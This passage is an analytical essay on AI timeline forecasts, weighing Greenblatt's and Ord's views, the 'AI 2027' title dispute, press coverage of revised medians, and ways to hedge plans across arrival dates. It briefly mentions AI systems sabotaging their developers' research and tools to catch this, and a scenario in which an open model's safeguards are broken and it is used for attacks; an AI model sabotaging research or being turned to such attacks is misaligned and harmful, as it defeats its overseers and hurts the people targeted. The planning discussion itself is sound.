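Ryan Greenblatt and Ord may disagree less about books than their headline figures suggest, because they are forecasting different events. Greenblatt gives a 50% chance within five years, which would leave the book with half its value, much less than Ord's figure. But Greenblatt's forecast is for the full automation of AI research, and Ord's is for AI that changes civilisation, which should come later. Greenblatt also gave a 25% chance of full automation within two and a half years, so his probability rises by about 10 points a year between the two dates. If transformative AI follows full automation by a year, he should give it about a 40% chance within five years, and the book keeps 60% of its value. If it follows by two and a half years, the chance is 25% and the book keeps 75%, which is nearly Ord's answer.

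The newest forecasts are much worse for the book. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows it down. A book begun now would have its main effect around the end of 2031, so it would keep less than 65% of its value under the lowest of these forecasts and less than 35% under the highest.

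Ord's calculation also assumes that all the book's benefits arrive in the fifth year. A successful book or research field does good for many years, and AI could cut those years short. Ord's median date for transformative AI is twelve years away, so the chance that it still hasn't arrived falls from 80% in the fifth year to 50% in the twelfth. If the book would do the same amount of good each year from the fifth to the twelfth, it keeps about 65% of its value instead of 80%.

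Even a large discount may not change someone's decision. Suppose the alternative to writing the book is a quick project that is certain to finish in time. Using Ord's 80%, the book is still the better choice if it would be more than $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times as valuable as the quick project. With a 50% chance of being too late, it would have to be more than twice as valuable. Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. His guess also accounts for the advantage of working directly on AI safety now, while few other people do. He thinks this advantage can sometimes matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

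### Does work for an early date carry over?

Greenblatt replies that preparing for an early date wastes little if AI comes late. He expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer pretty well to longer ones in most areas, and usually to do little harm if AI comes late. For example, a tool for catching an AI that sabotages its company's research would be useful in 2027 and probably still useful in 2032. In his experience, work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early; a doctorate that ends in 2031, for instance, would not help in 2027.

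How much this matters depends on how well the work carries over. Suppose that a quick project and a slow one are each worth 100 if AI arrives when they assume. If AI arrives late, the quick project is still worth 60. If AI arrives early, the slow project is worth only 10. With a probability $p$ of an early arrival, the quick project is better when

$$100p + 60(1-p) > 10p + 100(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 31%. If the quick project were worth only 20 in the late case, $p$ would have to be above 47%. A planner who sees a 40% chance of an early arrival should therefore choose the quick project if Greenblatt is right about transfer, and the slow one if he is badly wrong.

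There is little hard evidence about how well work done for an early date transfers to a later one. Greenblatt gave none, and the best available evidence is indirect. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their 2027 story, they found most of its qualitative predictions on schedule, while the measurable ones were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. If the same events arrive a year or two late, tools built for the earlier date should mostly still fit. But this tells us little about a delay of ten years, in which companies and techniques may both change. The grading also measures only the accuracy of predictions, and someone who predicts the future well could still build the wrong tools for it.

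The two plans for 2027 from around January 2025 provide a little more evidence. Much of what Marius Hobbhahn asked for, such as watching for sabotage and protecting models from theft, now appears among Anthropic's goals for early 2027. Nikola Jurkovic's advice about security clearances has held up less well. Technical work may transfer better than work that depends on a particular political forecast. But two plans are far too few to settle this, and less than two years have passed.

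One reader of Ord's essay offered some support for the other half of Greenblatt's claim. This reader had looked at research on problems other than alignment and had seen almost no reports on how to solve them if AI came soon. Most of the researchers seemed to assume they had plenty of time. The reader thought that if they didn't, pausing AI was the best answer.

Slow work can be very useful on a short timeline if somebody started it early enough. In one of Ord's examples, Dafoe started work on AI governance about ten years ago, and people preparing for AI in 2027 now rely on the field he helped to create. Slow work fails only if AI arrives before it matures, so its poor record in the short run is a weak reason for everyone in AI safety to stop taking on new slow projects.

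### Work that nobody can rush

People who prepared for 2027 can change their plans later, but they can't get back the years they would have spent on slow work. Some of that work has to be done in order, so doubling the budget in the last year won't make up for a late start. A new field, for example, needs a few people to define its questions before anyone can teach it, and its first students have to graduate before they can supervise a second generation of researchers.

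Late starts are also costly for anything that compounds. If a field grows by 21% a year, as technical AI safety has, then starting it two years later leaves it smaller at every later date by

$$1 - \frac{1}{1.21^2} \approx 32\%.$$

A short timeline can lead someone to put off slow work repeatedly. From December 2022 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was always between about two and a half and five years away, according to a history published by AI Futures Project. Anyone who shared his view would have thought throughout those three years that a five-year project would probably finish too late. But someone who started one in December 2022 would now be four-fifths of the way through.

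A student who turned down a four-year doctorate that same December would have been finishing it about now had they accepted. Even on Kokotajlo's median at the time, which was 2027, there was just enough time for it. The student may still have been right to turn it down, since four years at a safety organisation could easily have been worth more, but that is a different reason from having no time for the degree.

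### Choosing a title

The second cost is to credibility, and it falls mostly on people who publish their early date. *AI 2027* got its title through a survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his successful 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". His colleagues had persuaded him that the title should be short and include the year. Looking back, he thought only his third choice would have been better than the title they used, and its proposed web address also included 2027.

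In mid-2025 one critic asked whether the team really believed in such a short timeline or had wanted a date close enough to frighten people. The critic thought that trying to frighten people risked exhausting readers and crying wolf. Kokotajlo answered that he really had believed the timeline was that short, and that his median had since moved to the end of 2028.

Alternatively, the team may have believed there was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2027, thought most people put it far lower, and wanted them to take it seriously. The critic found this motive plausible but doubted the plan would work, arguing that most people treat a 10% chance of disaster either as nothing or as a certainty. The critic expected that by 2028 they would either have forgotten the story or be using its failure to dismiss later, more credible warnings. This is the most serious form of the complaint, because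 people would stop heeding the warning before the danger came.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, later wrote that when he saw the title "AI 2027" he thought the team was "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for a short-term gain. He hadn't told them because he didn't expect them to listen. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. Yudkowsky acknowledged that not speaking up may have been a mistake.

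Others defended the title. One reader thought none of the alternatives would have attracted as much attention, and that the story did more good than harm even if AI came later. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the debate took place, thought that people who believe AI is coming soon should say so loudly, so that others can treat the problem with proper urgency and see plainly if the forecast was wrong. The computer scientist Boaz Barak considered the team's timelines too short but didn't think the title mattered much. He argued that nobody will blame the team for the year if AI is clearly out of the ordinary by the end of 2027, and that the title "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped if it isn't.

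Barak is probably right about a two-year difference. But a title with no year would have avoided the problem, and Kokotajlo's third choice was close to that.

People certainly read the story, and JD Vance, the American vice-president, appeared to refer to it in an interview in May 2025. But nobody knows how many of them read it because of the year in its title. It's even harder to find anything a government did because of the date.

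### A date or a deadline

Ord thinks most people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". He expects complaints in 2027 because so many people have heard of the story and so many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction.

Some readers were looking forward to it. *My AI Predictions for 2027* opens with its writer imagining Christmas 2027, drinking eggnog and gloating about having been right. The writer realised that this wouldn't count without a public forecast, and so predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. One of the scenario's authors replied that the whole team also expected AI to take longer than 2027, and asked for the writer's median. (METR's guess that AI now causes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes the prediction about self-improvement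 look doubtful, though a good deal depends on "meaningfully".)

The team had warned people that the date could be later. *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander's launch post, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and Kokotajlo says he also mentioned his slightly later median in interviews at the time. But a title reaches more people than a qualification in a subtitle or an interview. One commenter on Ord's essay thought the team should have chosen a year between 2028 and 2030, which would still have sounded alarmingly soon to the public and kept the story relevant for longer. Another replied that somebody who thinks a serious danger could come much earlier than people expect should arguably warn them about the early date, even if it's less than 50% likely.

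It's also quite hard to find a better way to state a timeline. Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out such AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. The commenter who wanted a later year thought this might work for officials but not for friends, who would find a range of dates pathetically vague. Somebody else proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, as American universities do for the test scores of students they admit, but the first commenter expected this to confuse more than 90% of people.

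### "Officially postponed"

In November 2025 Kokotajlo posted that events seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than in the story. He wrote that his timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still, at "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and longtime critic of exaggerated claims about AI, treated this as an admission of failure. He argued that people had been building their world around a fantasy. By his account, Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry and felt he had been misled. On 22 November the team added a note to *AI 2027* "to prevent misunderstandings", repeating that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median.

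"Postponed" was a poor description, since the authors had never scheduled anything, and forecasters should announce when they change their minds. But Krishnan's reported anger is a real problem. An adviser in his position who concludes that he was misled may give the next warning less attention, even if a footnote had the right figures and the next warning comes from somebody else.

Marcus had criticized the story earlier, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He called it masterful as vivid writing but useless as an analysis of which futures were likely, because it seriously considered only one. He guessed that the team had picked a nightmare and worked to make it plausible. That guess doesn't fit the team's account, which is that they took the year from Kokotajlo's median at the time. His complaint about the missing alternatives is stronger.

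Marcus also thinks early dates do harm even before they pass. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argued that talk of imminent AGI had mainly made AI companies more powerful, by leading people to believe promises the companies hadn't kept, and had drowned out calmer predictions. It's plausible that investors and governments take a company more seriously if its critics also say its product may soon rule the world. It's hard to tell how much of the companies' power comes from this, since they also have billions of dollars in sales. Marcus does want people to prepare, and he thinks even ten to twenty years wouldn't be long.

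### How the newspapers reported the delay

The team released a new forecasting model at the end of December 2025, and in January several newspapers reported that the date had moved. The *Guardian*'s article, which the *Irish Examiner* reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It gave the early 2030s as the new date for AI that can code by itself, and 2034 for superintelligence. It did mention that 2027 had been only a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected AI to take longer.

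AI Futures Project replied that the articles contained substantial errors. Several reporters had confused most-likely years with medians. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had also implied that results based on Eli Lifland's settings, which the model's website showed by default, were Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was more than two years earlier than Lifland's. The team also objected that the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied it was originally confident about 2027.

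The reporters also got the order of events wrong. The Independent presented Kokotajlo's post about slower progress as his explanation of the new forecast, but he wrote the post in November, before the new model came out.

Some of the confusion was the team's own fault. It conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most-likely year very prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. The newspapers were also right about the direction, since both men's medians really had moved later. What their readers couldn't see was how small that change was beside the earlier ones:

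| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Lifland inferred the 2018 figure from Kokotajlo's answer to a related question. Lifland's median forecast moved 29 years closer between 2021 and April 2025, then about four years further away, and the newspapers covered only the second change.

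The team's revision was part of a much wider shift to later dates, though its title made it the easiest one to report. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's first reasoning models made short timelines popular early in 2025. In the second half of the year, forecasts moved to dates even later than those predicted before the models appeared.

### After the dates moved back

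The next three revisions all moved the dates earlier. AI Futures Project brought its medians forward in April 2026, reminding readers that it had said it would update in both directions, and brought them forward again slightly in August. In the title of its November update, it announced that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 after all. Ten months after the reports of a delay, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of the military news site Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

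Before these revisions, a reader had complained that the team seemed to add a year every time it discussed its forecast, going from 2027 to 2028, then 2029, then 2030. A forecaster who always moves in the same direction should have moved further the first time. The revisions ended that pattern. But the reader also complained that the prediction seemed to change with each new event, and that objection still applies to a forecast that moves two or three years later and then back again within two years. The late 2026 shift could also reverse, as the previous one did.

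They also make it too soon to say that the team cried wolf, because it is December 2026 and the year in the title hasn't begun.

If 2027 does pass quietly, how much trust should the team lose? Suppose a reader is unsure whether to believe a forecaster who gave AGI a 40% chance by the end of 2027 or a sceptic who gave it 2%, and thinks each equally likely to be right. A quiet year had a 60% chance on the first view and a 98% chance on the second. Afterwards, the reader should give the sceptic a probability of

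$$\frac{0.98}{0.98 + 0.60} \approx 62\%.$$

That is a fairly small loss of trust. After the same quiet year, a reader who thought the forecaster had been 95% sure would give the sceptic a $0.98/(0.98 + 0.05) \approx 95\%$ chance of being right. Much of the harm from naming a year therefore comes from people misremembering the forecast as a deadline.

The team can rely less on that defence than it could in 2025. Kokotajlo thought then that AGI would probably not arrive by 2027, the year in which the original story was set. Now he and his colleagues all think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If one doesn't arrive by then, they won't be able to reply that 2027 was only the most likely year. Mowshowitz worries that some people are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as their baseline. Even without a slowdown, he would be surprised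 but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

Anthropic's well-known prediction of extremely powerful AI by early 2027 can be tested sooner. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before METR's report, Greenblatt expected the prediction to be clearly falsified by mid-2027. He also noted that only some of the company's statements sounded as if it thought the prediction more likely than not, so even here people may disagree about how much a miss should count.

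If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, that might not mean the forecast was mistaken. Lifland and his colleagues are now urging the AI companies to pause, or at least to slow down a great deal. If the companies listen, that could be why no such system arrived, though it would be very hard to prove that one would have arrived otherwise.

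## How can people prepare for an early date without betting everything on it?

A planner who sees a 25% chance of transformative AI within four years might devote 40% of their effort to preparing for it. That share is larger than the probability, perhaps because few other people are preparing for the early date, but it leaves most of the effort for later dates. Toby Ord calls this hedging. A planner who devoted 95% to the early date would be betting on it, and would have almost nothing ready if transformative AI took fifteen years to arrive.

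In his essay for Forethought, Ord strongly recommends that governments, civil society and academics hedge more. He thinks people who already work on AI safety hedge a great deal, but he worries that they may have started betting on an early date. He isn't sure, because it's hard to know everything they are working on. He sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but this is weak evidence, since people often appeal for whatever they think is missing.

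Ord considers the governments' mistake the bigger one. When he said so in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Rob Wiblin replied that even officials who expect AI soon seem to do almost nothing differently. So finding out whether people are hedging would require looking at how they spend their time and money, because asking when they expect AI wouldn't reveal it.

### A count that nobody has made

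Somebody could check whether specialists are betting everything on an early date by listing their projects, recording the money and staff time behind each, and noting which arrival dates the results would be useful for. A tool that an AI company could install next spring and still use in 2035 would count towards both early and late dates. Delaney suggested counting effort by timeline in his essay on which dates to act on, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

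Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists money by funder, and the 2025 study of the field's growth counted staff by type of work. Neither sorts them by the date people are preparing for. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) reports the views of 59 people who attended a private summit. The organisers asked which risks and kinds of work deserve more resources, but not which dates people were preparing for.

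The survey does help to show what a bet would look like. AGI in its questions meant AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave this a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. If effort before 2030 counts three times as much as later effort, which is the rough multiplier in *Timelines to what?*, the early period should get

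$$\frac{0.25 \times 3}{0.25 \times 3 + 0.75} = 50\%$$

of the total. By the respondents' own forecasts, then, a field that spent half its effort on dates before 2030 would be hedging, and one that spent 90% would be betting. (These respondents don't represent everyone. One critic guessed that the people invited stood for perhaps 30% of the thinking about AI safety and existential risk.)

One reader of Ord's essay argued that specialists don't hedge well against an early arrival, because too many of them try to make AI safe and too few try to slow it down. The sooner AI arrives, the reader said, the less likely anyone is to have worked out how to make it safe. If that's right, a field could aim nearly all its work at 2028 and still be badly prepared for it, which a count of work by date wouldn't show.

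### Dividing the work

The town in Ord's volcano example needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes within a year, and should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case it is ten years away. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his interview, Ord wants governments and the safety community to make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date, while individuals specialise in what they are well placed to do.

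Suppose four teams can each join one of two projects, one preparing for AI that arrives early and the other for AI that arrives late. AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late. The first team on the early project would lower the risk of catastrophe by 8 percentage points if AI arrives early, while the first team on the late project would lower it by 4 points if AI arrives late. Each further team on a project adds half as much as the one before.

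| Teams on the early project | Teams on the late project | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4.5 points |
| 3 | 1 | 7.0 points |
| 2 | 2 | 7.8 points |
| 1 | 3 | 7.3 points |
| 0 | 4 | 5.25 points |

An even split is nearly 50% better than putting everyone on the likelier date, and over 70% better than putting everyone on the date with more leverage. This advantage depends on diminishing returns. If every team added as much as the first, all four should join the late project, which would lower the risk by 11.2 points.

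The teams will reach the even split by themselves if they choose one at a time and can see what the others have chosen. The first joins the late project, where it adds 2.8 points on average, instead of the 2.4 it would add to the early one. A second team on the late project would add only 1.4, so the next team joins the early one, and the last two divide in the same way. But if all four choose at once and in secret, each will pick the late project, for a total of only 5.25 points. This is a practical reason to count how much effort is going toward each date.

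Specialising saves time as well. Suppose each of two projects takes three months to learn. In a year, a person who works on one has nine useful months, and a person who works on both has six. A field that hedged by having everyone work on both would have a third less useful time than one where people specialised.

Some projects also make sense only at one end of the range. Ord told Wiblin that there's no point in trying to build a European alternative to America's leading AI projects if transformative AI is two years away, but that this could be the most important thing to do if it is ten years away. An official who planned for the midpoint of six years might end up with a project that is too small if AI takes ten years and isn't ready in time if it takes two.

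### Several stories at different speeds

A single organisation, such as a ministry, may have to prepare for several dates at once, and can write a scenario for each. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each. They differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. For each scenario, the centre also chose a starting rate of growth for the computing power used in the year's largest training run:

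| Scenario | What happens | Starting growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI runs short of good data and settles into useful but narrow jobs | 2.5 times |
| Big AI | A few companies sell capable AI agents and gain great power | 3 times |
| Diplomacy | A serious AI incident slows development | 3.25 times |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete, leading to war or a long stand-off | 3.25 times |
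| Takeoff | AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent | 3.5 times |

In the Plateau scenario, a fictional company called FrontierAI bets on a training run five times larger than any public one. In one ending, the result disappoints, AI shares collapse, and people keep using the tools they already have. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download. By December 2027, a group of researchers has broken that model's safeguards, and hackers use it to overwhelm shops and local governments. Someone who had read only *AI 2027* would be unlikely to consider that even slow progress could cause a crisis.

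The wider range means less depth. In the second ending, the United States, the European Union and China quickly pass matching laws against publishing large models. The story covers this in one sentence, without explaining how the three rivals agreed or how they check for cheating. The AI Futures Project found the gap in its own plan for such an agreement only by writing it out in much more detail.

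Planners who use several scenarios can keep planning when one turns out to be wrong. In the Plateau scenario, progress has slowed further by late 2026 and investors are leaving. In reality, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A planner can now give the Plateau scenario less weight and keep using the other four. It would be rash to discard it, because progress could still level off later.

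It's hard to know how many scenarios to write, because each added condition multiplies the number of combinations. Convergence Analysis starts with three dates for AGI and three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives $3 \times 3 = 9$ scenarios. Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law used four conditions with three possible values each and one with six, which gives $3^4 \times 6 = 486$. Kilian and colleagues used 14 conditions and got 15,116,544. Convergence Analysis estimates that people can work through the combinations by ordinary reasoning only up to about four to six conditions.

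Hua and Belfield considered their conditions almost entirely one at a time, which can hide how the conditions interact. A planner might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, and might also hope that AI is easy to make safe. But if safety is easy, AGI in five years could be the better outcome, since people would get the benefits sooner. Kilian and colleagues instead surveyed experts and used a computer to find four clusters in their answers. Those four scenarios are a useful guide to the future only if the experts' judgments about it are reliable.

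CFG relied more on its own judgement. It picked its nine yes-or-no conditions from a list of 25, choosing ones with fairly independent causes, and used simple rules to narrow down the combinations. For example, its researchers didn't expect an AI arms race unless AI could greatly speed up AI research. That rule removes $2^7 = 128$ of the 512 combinations. Another rule excludes combinations in which one developer has a clear lead, America is only narrowly ahead of China, and there is no international agreement. It covers 64 combinations, but the first rule had already removed 16 of them, so 336 remain after both rules.

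Such rules make the work manageable, but they also leave out plausible scenarios. Governments have raced for weapons that turned out to matter less than they feared, so they might well race for AI before it can do much research. A ministry that tested its plans only on the remaining scenarios wouldn't learn how well they would work in such a race.

### Actions that help at many dates

*AI Clarity*, a 2024 research agenda from Convergence Analysis, proposes looking for the strategies that best reduce existential risk across all plausible scenarios. Similar ideas are common in the study of decisions under deep uncertainty, where people don't know, or can't agree on, how likely each outcome is. An action is robust if it works acceptably well across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it isn't the best choice in any of them.

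One way to choose among plans without probabilities is to look at regret. The regret of plan $a$ in future $s$ is the gap between its result, $u(a,s)$, and the best result that any available plan $b$ would have achieved in that future:

$$R(a,s) = \max_b u(b,s) - u(a,s).$$

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose three plans have these payoffs:

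| Plan | AI arrives early | AI arrives late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only quick work | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Only slow work | 0 | 120 | 100 |
| Some of each | 60 | 80 | 40 |

The rule favours doing some of each, which is never more than 40 points below the best plan. But if the planner has good reason to put the chance of an early arrival at only 25%, slow work is worth 90 points on average and the mixture only 75. The planner would then be giving up 15 points on average to avoid a large regret.

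Ord's list of 14 mistakes includes choosing a plan that minimises regret instead of one that maximises impact. He seems to mean regret as a feeling, not Savage's rule. People dread spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete, but feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't mean the decision was wrong. His objection also applies to Savage's rule whenever the planner has probabilities worth trusting.

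People planning for AI often have several conflicting forecasts. Suppose one trusted forecaster gives an early arrival a 20% chance and another gives it 65%. Slow work is the best plan under the first forecast, and quick work is the best under the second. Choosing only slow work could leave the planner 30 points behind the best plan, and choosing only quick work could leave them 60 points behind. The mixture of slow and quick work is 20 points behind under the first forecast and 5 points behind under the second, so it is a sensible choice for someone who can't tell which forecaster is right. It also has the highest average payoff whenever the chance of an early arrival is between 40% and 60%.

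Minimax regret also has an odd flaw, because adding an option the planner rejects can change which of the other options they choose. For example, the planner might add a ten-year project that scores 200 if AI arrives late and −50 if it arrives early. The best possible late result would then be 200, so the mixture's largest regret would rise from 40 to 120, while that of slow work would stay at 100. The new project's largest regret would be 150, so the planner would reject it but switch from the mixture to slow work.

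Robust actions are harder to find than to define. Delaney thinks work on American government policy matters on nearly all timelines. He expects policy work inside AI companies to matter even on very short timelines, and work on Chinese domestic policy or with middle powers to matter more on medium and long ones. A reader suggested a table of actions and dates, with each action rated high, medium or low for each date. Even without precise numbers, the table could help people spot an action that rates high for every date, or a date that everyone has neglected.

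In March 2025 about 30 people, including security officials and AI researchers, did something similar at a workshop in Ottawa. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes five scenarios for 2030, ranging from AI that has barely improved to superintelligence that nobody can control. It suggests international cooperation as part of the response to each of the three scenarios with superintelligence. But the cooperation would have to prevent a war in one scenario, stop a single power from dominating the world in another, and keep anyone from building uncontrollable AI in the third. A treaty that achieved one of these aims might do nothing for the others, so the shared recommendation may be less robust than it looks.

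Defence against cyberattacks may be a better candidate. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend it even if AI stalls, and the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario shows why a country might need it even if progress is slow. If AI arrives early, better security would also make it harder to steal the most powerful models.

Some campaigners say they can also ask for a pause in AI development whatever the latest forecast is. But a pause could still fail for other reasons. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence that would end only if society found a compelling reason to lift it. According to the summary of his interview, computing power could pile up during the ban, and many developers could wait just below the limit, ready to race once it ended. However, a long moratorium could become easier to keep if people got used to it and investors stopped betting on its end.

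People can also avoid actions that would hurt their position if AI arrives late. Ord argues that if AI may take a long time, they should be less willing to make statements that would later discredit them, or to compromise their values to please whoever runs today's companies and governments. He also recommends spending less time on daily AI news. If AI came early, people who followed this advice would lose little, except perhaps some influence over those now in charge.

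### Signs for changing the plan

A planner who can't settle on a date can decide what evidence would change the plan. A useful test has a measurement, a threshold, a deadline and a resulting action. A funder might decide to pay for 20 doctorates if, by the end of 2028, no independent evaluator has found AI doing most of the research at an AI company. Writing this down in advance makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result, or to change course every time a new model is impressive.

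Given the payoffs in the table, a sign is worth watching only if it could change the planner's choice of work. Suppose the planner starts with a 50% probability of early arrival, and a certain sign has an 80% chance of appearing if AI will arrive early and a 20% chance if it will arrive late. If the sign appears, the probability of early arrival rises to 80%, and the planner should do only quick work, for an average of 84 points. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 20%, and the planner should do only slow work, for an average of 96. A planner who could check for the sign before starting would therefore average 90 points, compared with 70 for the mixture. But a sign with chances of 55% and 45% would move the probability only to 55% or 45%, and the planner could ignore it because the mixture would still be the best plan.

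CFG's scenarios include two measurements that could serve as signs, though CFG offered them only as illustrations. One is the computing power used for the largest training run. It initially grows 3.5 times a year in Takeoff and 2.5 times a year in Plateau, so after a year Takeoff is only $3.5/2.5 = 1.4$ times ahead. Outsiders could easily miss that gap because companies often keep the figures secret.

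The other is the score on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from METR on which 1 matches a strong reference solution. CFG started from a score of 0.75 in 2024. It usually added 0.05 to 0.1 a year in its slower scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in its faster ones. After three such years, AI would score about 0.9 to 1.05 in a slow world and 1.35 to 1.5 in a fast one. But CFG expected the test to stop being informative before scores reached about 1.7, so a planner would soon need another. The AI Futures Project applies the same idea more broadly by regularly comparing events with its 2027 story.

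Forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Anyone who changed projects each time would have finished very little. Planners can switch less often by setting a separate threshold for each direction. For example, they could concentrate on quick work when the probability of an early date rises above 60%, concentrate on slow work when it falls below 40%, and keep their current focus when it is in between.

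### Is it easier to switch from short to long?

Delaney's claim that it's easier to switch from short-timeline work to long-timeline work than the reverse depends on how long each kind of work takes.

Suppose AI will arrive in either three years or twelve, and planners will find out which after two years. A quick project takes two years and a slow one takes eight. If planners start with the quick project and learn that AI is arriving on the later date, they still have ten years, enough for the slow project. If they start with the slow project and learn that AI is arriving on the earlier date, they have only one year left, too little for the quick project. Delaney's claim holds here, but it fails if the later date is nine years away, because planners who switch would have only seven years for the eight-year project.

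Starting with quick work can be the better choice even if switching to slow work later loses over half of the slow work's value. In the payoff table, slow work scores 120 if AI arrives late. Suppose planners who start with slow work can still score 30 by switching to quick work if AI arrives early. At even odds, they average 75. Planners who start with quick work score 100 if AI arrives early, so they average more than 75 as long as their delayed slow work scores more than 50 if AI arrives late.

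Delaney already makes an exception for community building, and his claim is also doubtful for slow work that teaches useful skills. A doctoral student in machine learning who becomes convinced that AI is two years away can leave and join an AI company within months, and will probably be better at the job for having studied. An organisation of engineers who build monitoring tools may find it much harder to switch to negotiating treaties.

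The claim also assumes that people will notice when it's time to switch. A sudden jump in AI's abilities is hard to miss, but there may never be an announcement that AI is ten years away. Anyone waiting for Daniel Kokotajlo's median to become distant would have waited for the whole three years to January 2026. The funder's rule about doctorates therefore needs a deadline, because without one the funder could put off the decision every year.

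A little slow work now also makes a later switch easier. If nobody is working on a subject now, a funder who decides in 2029 that there is plenty of time will have money for 20 students but no one to teach them.
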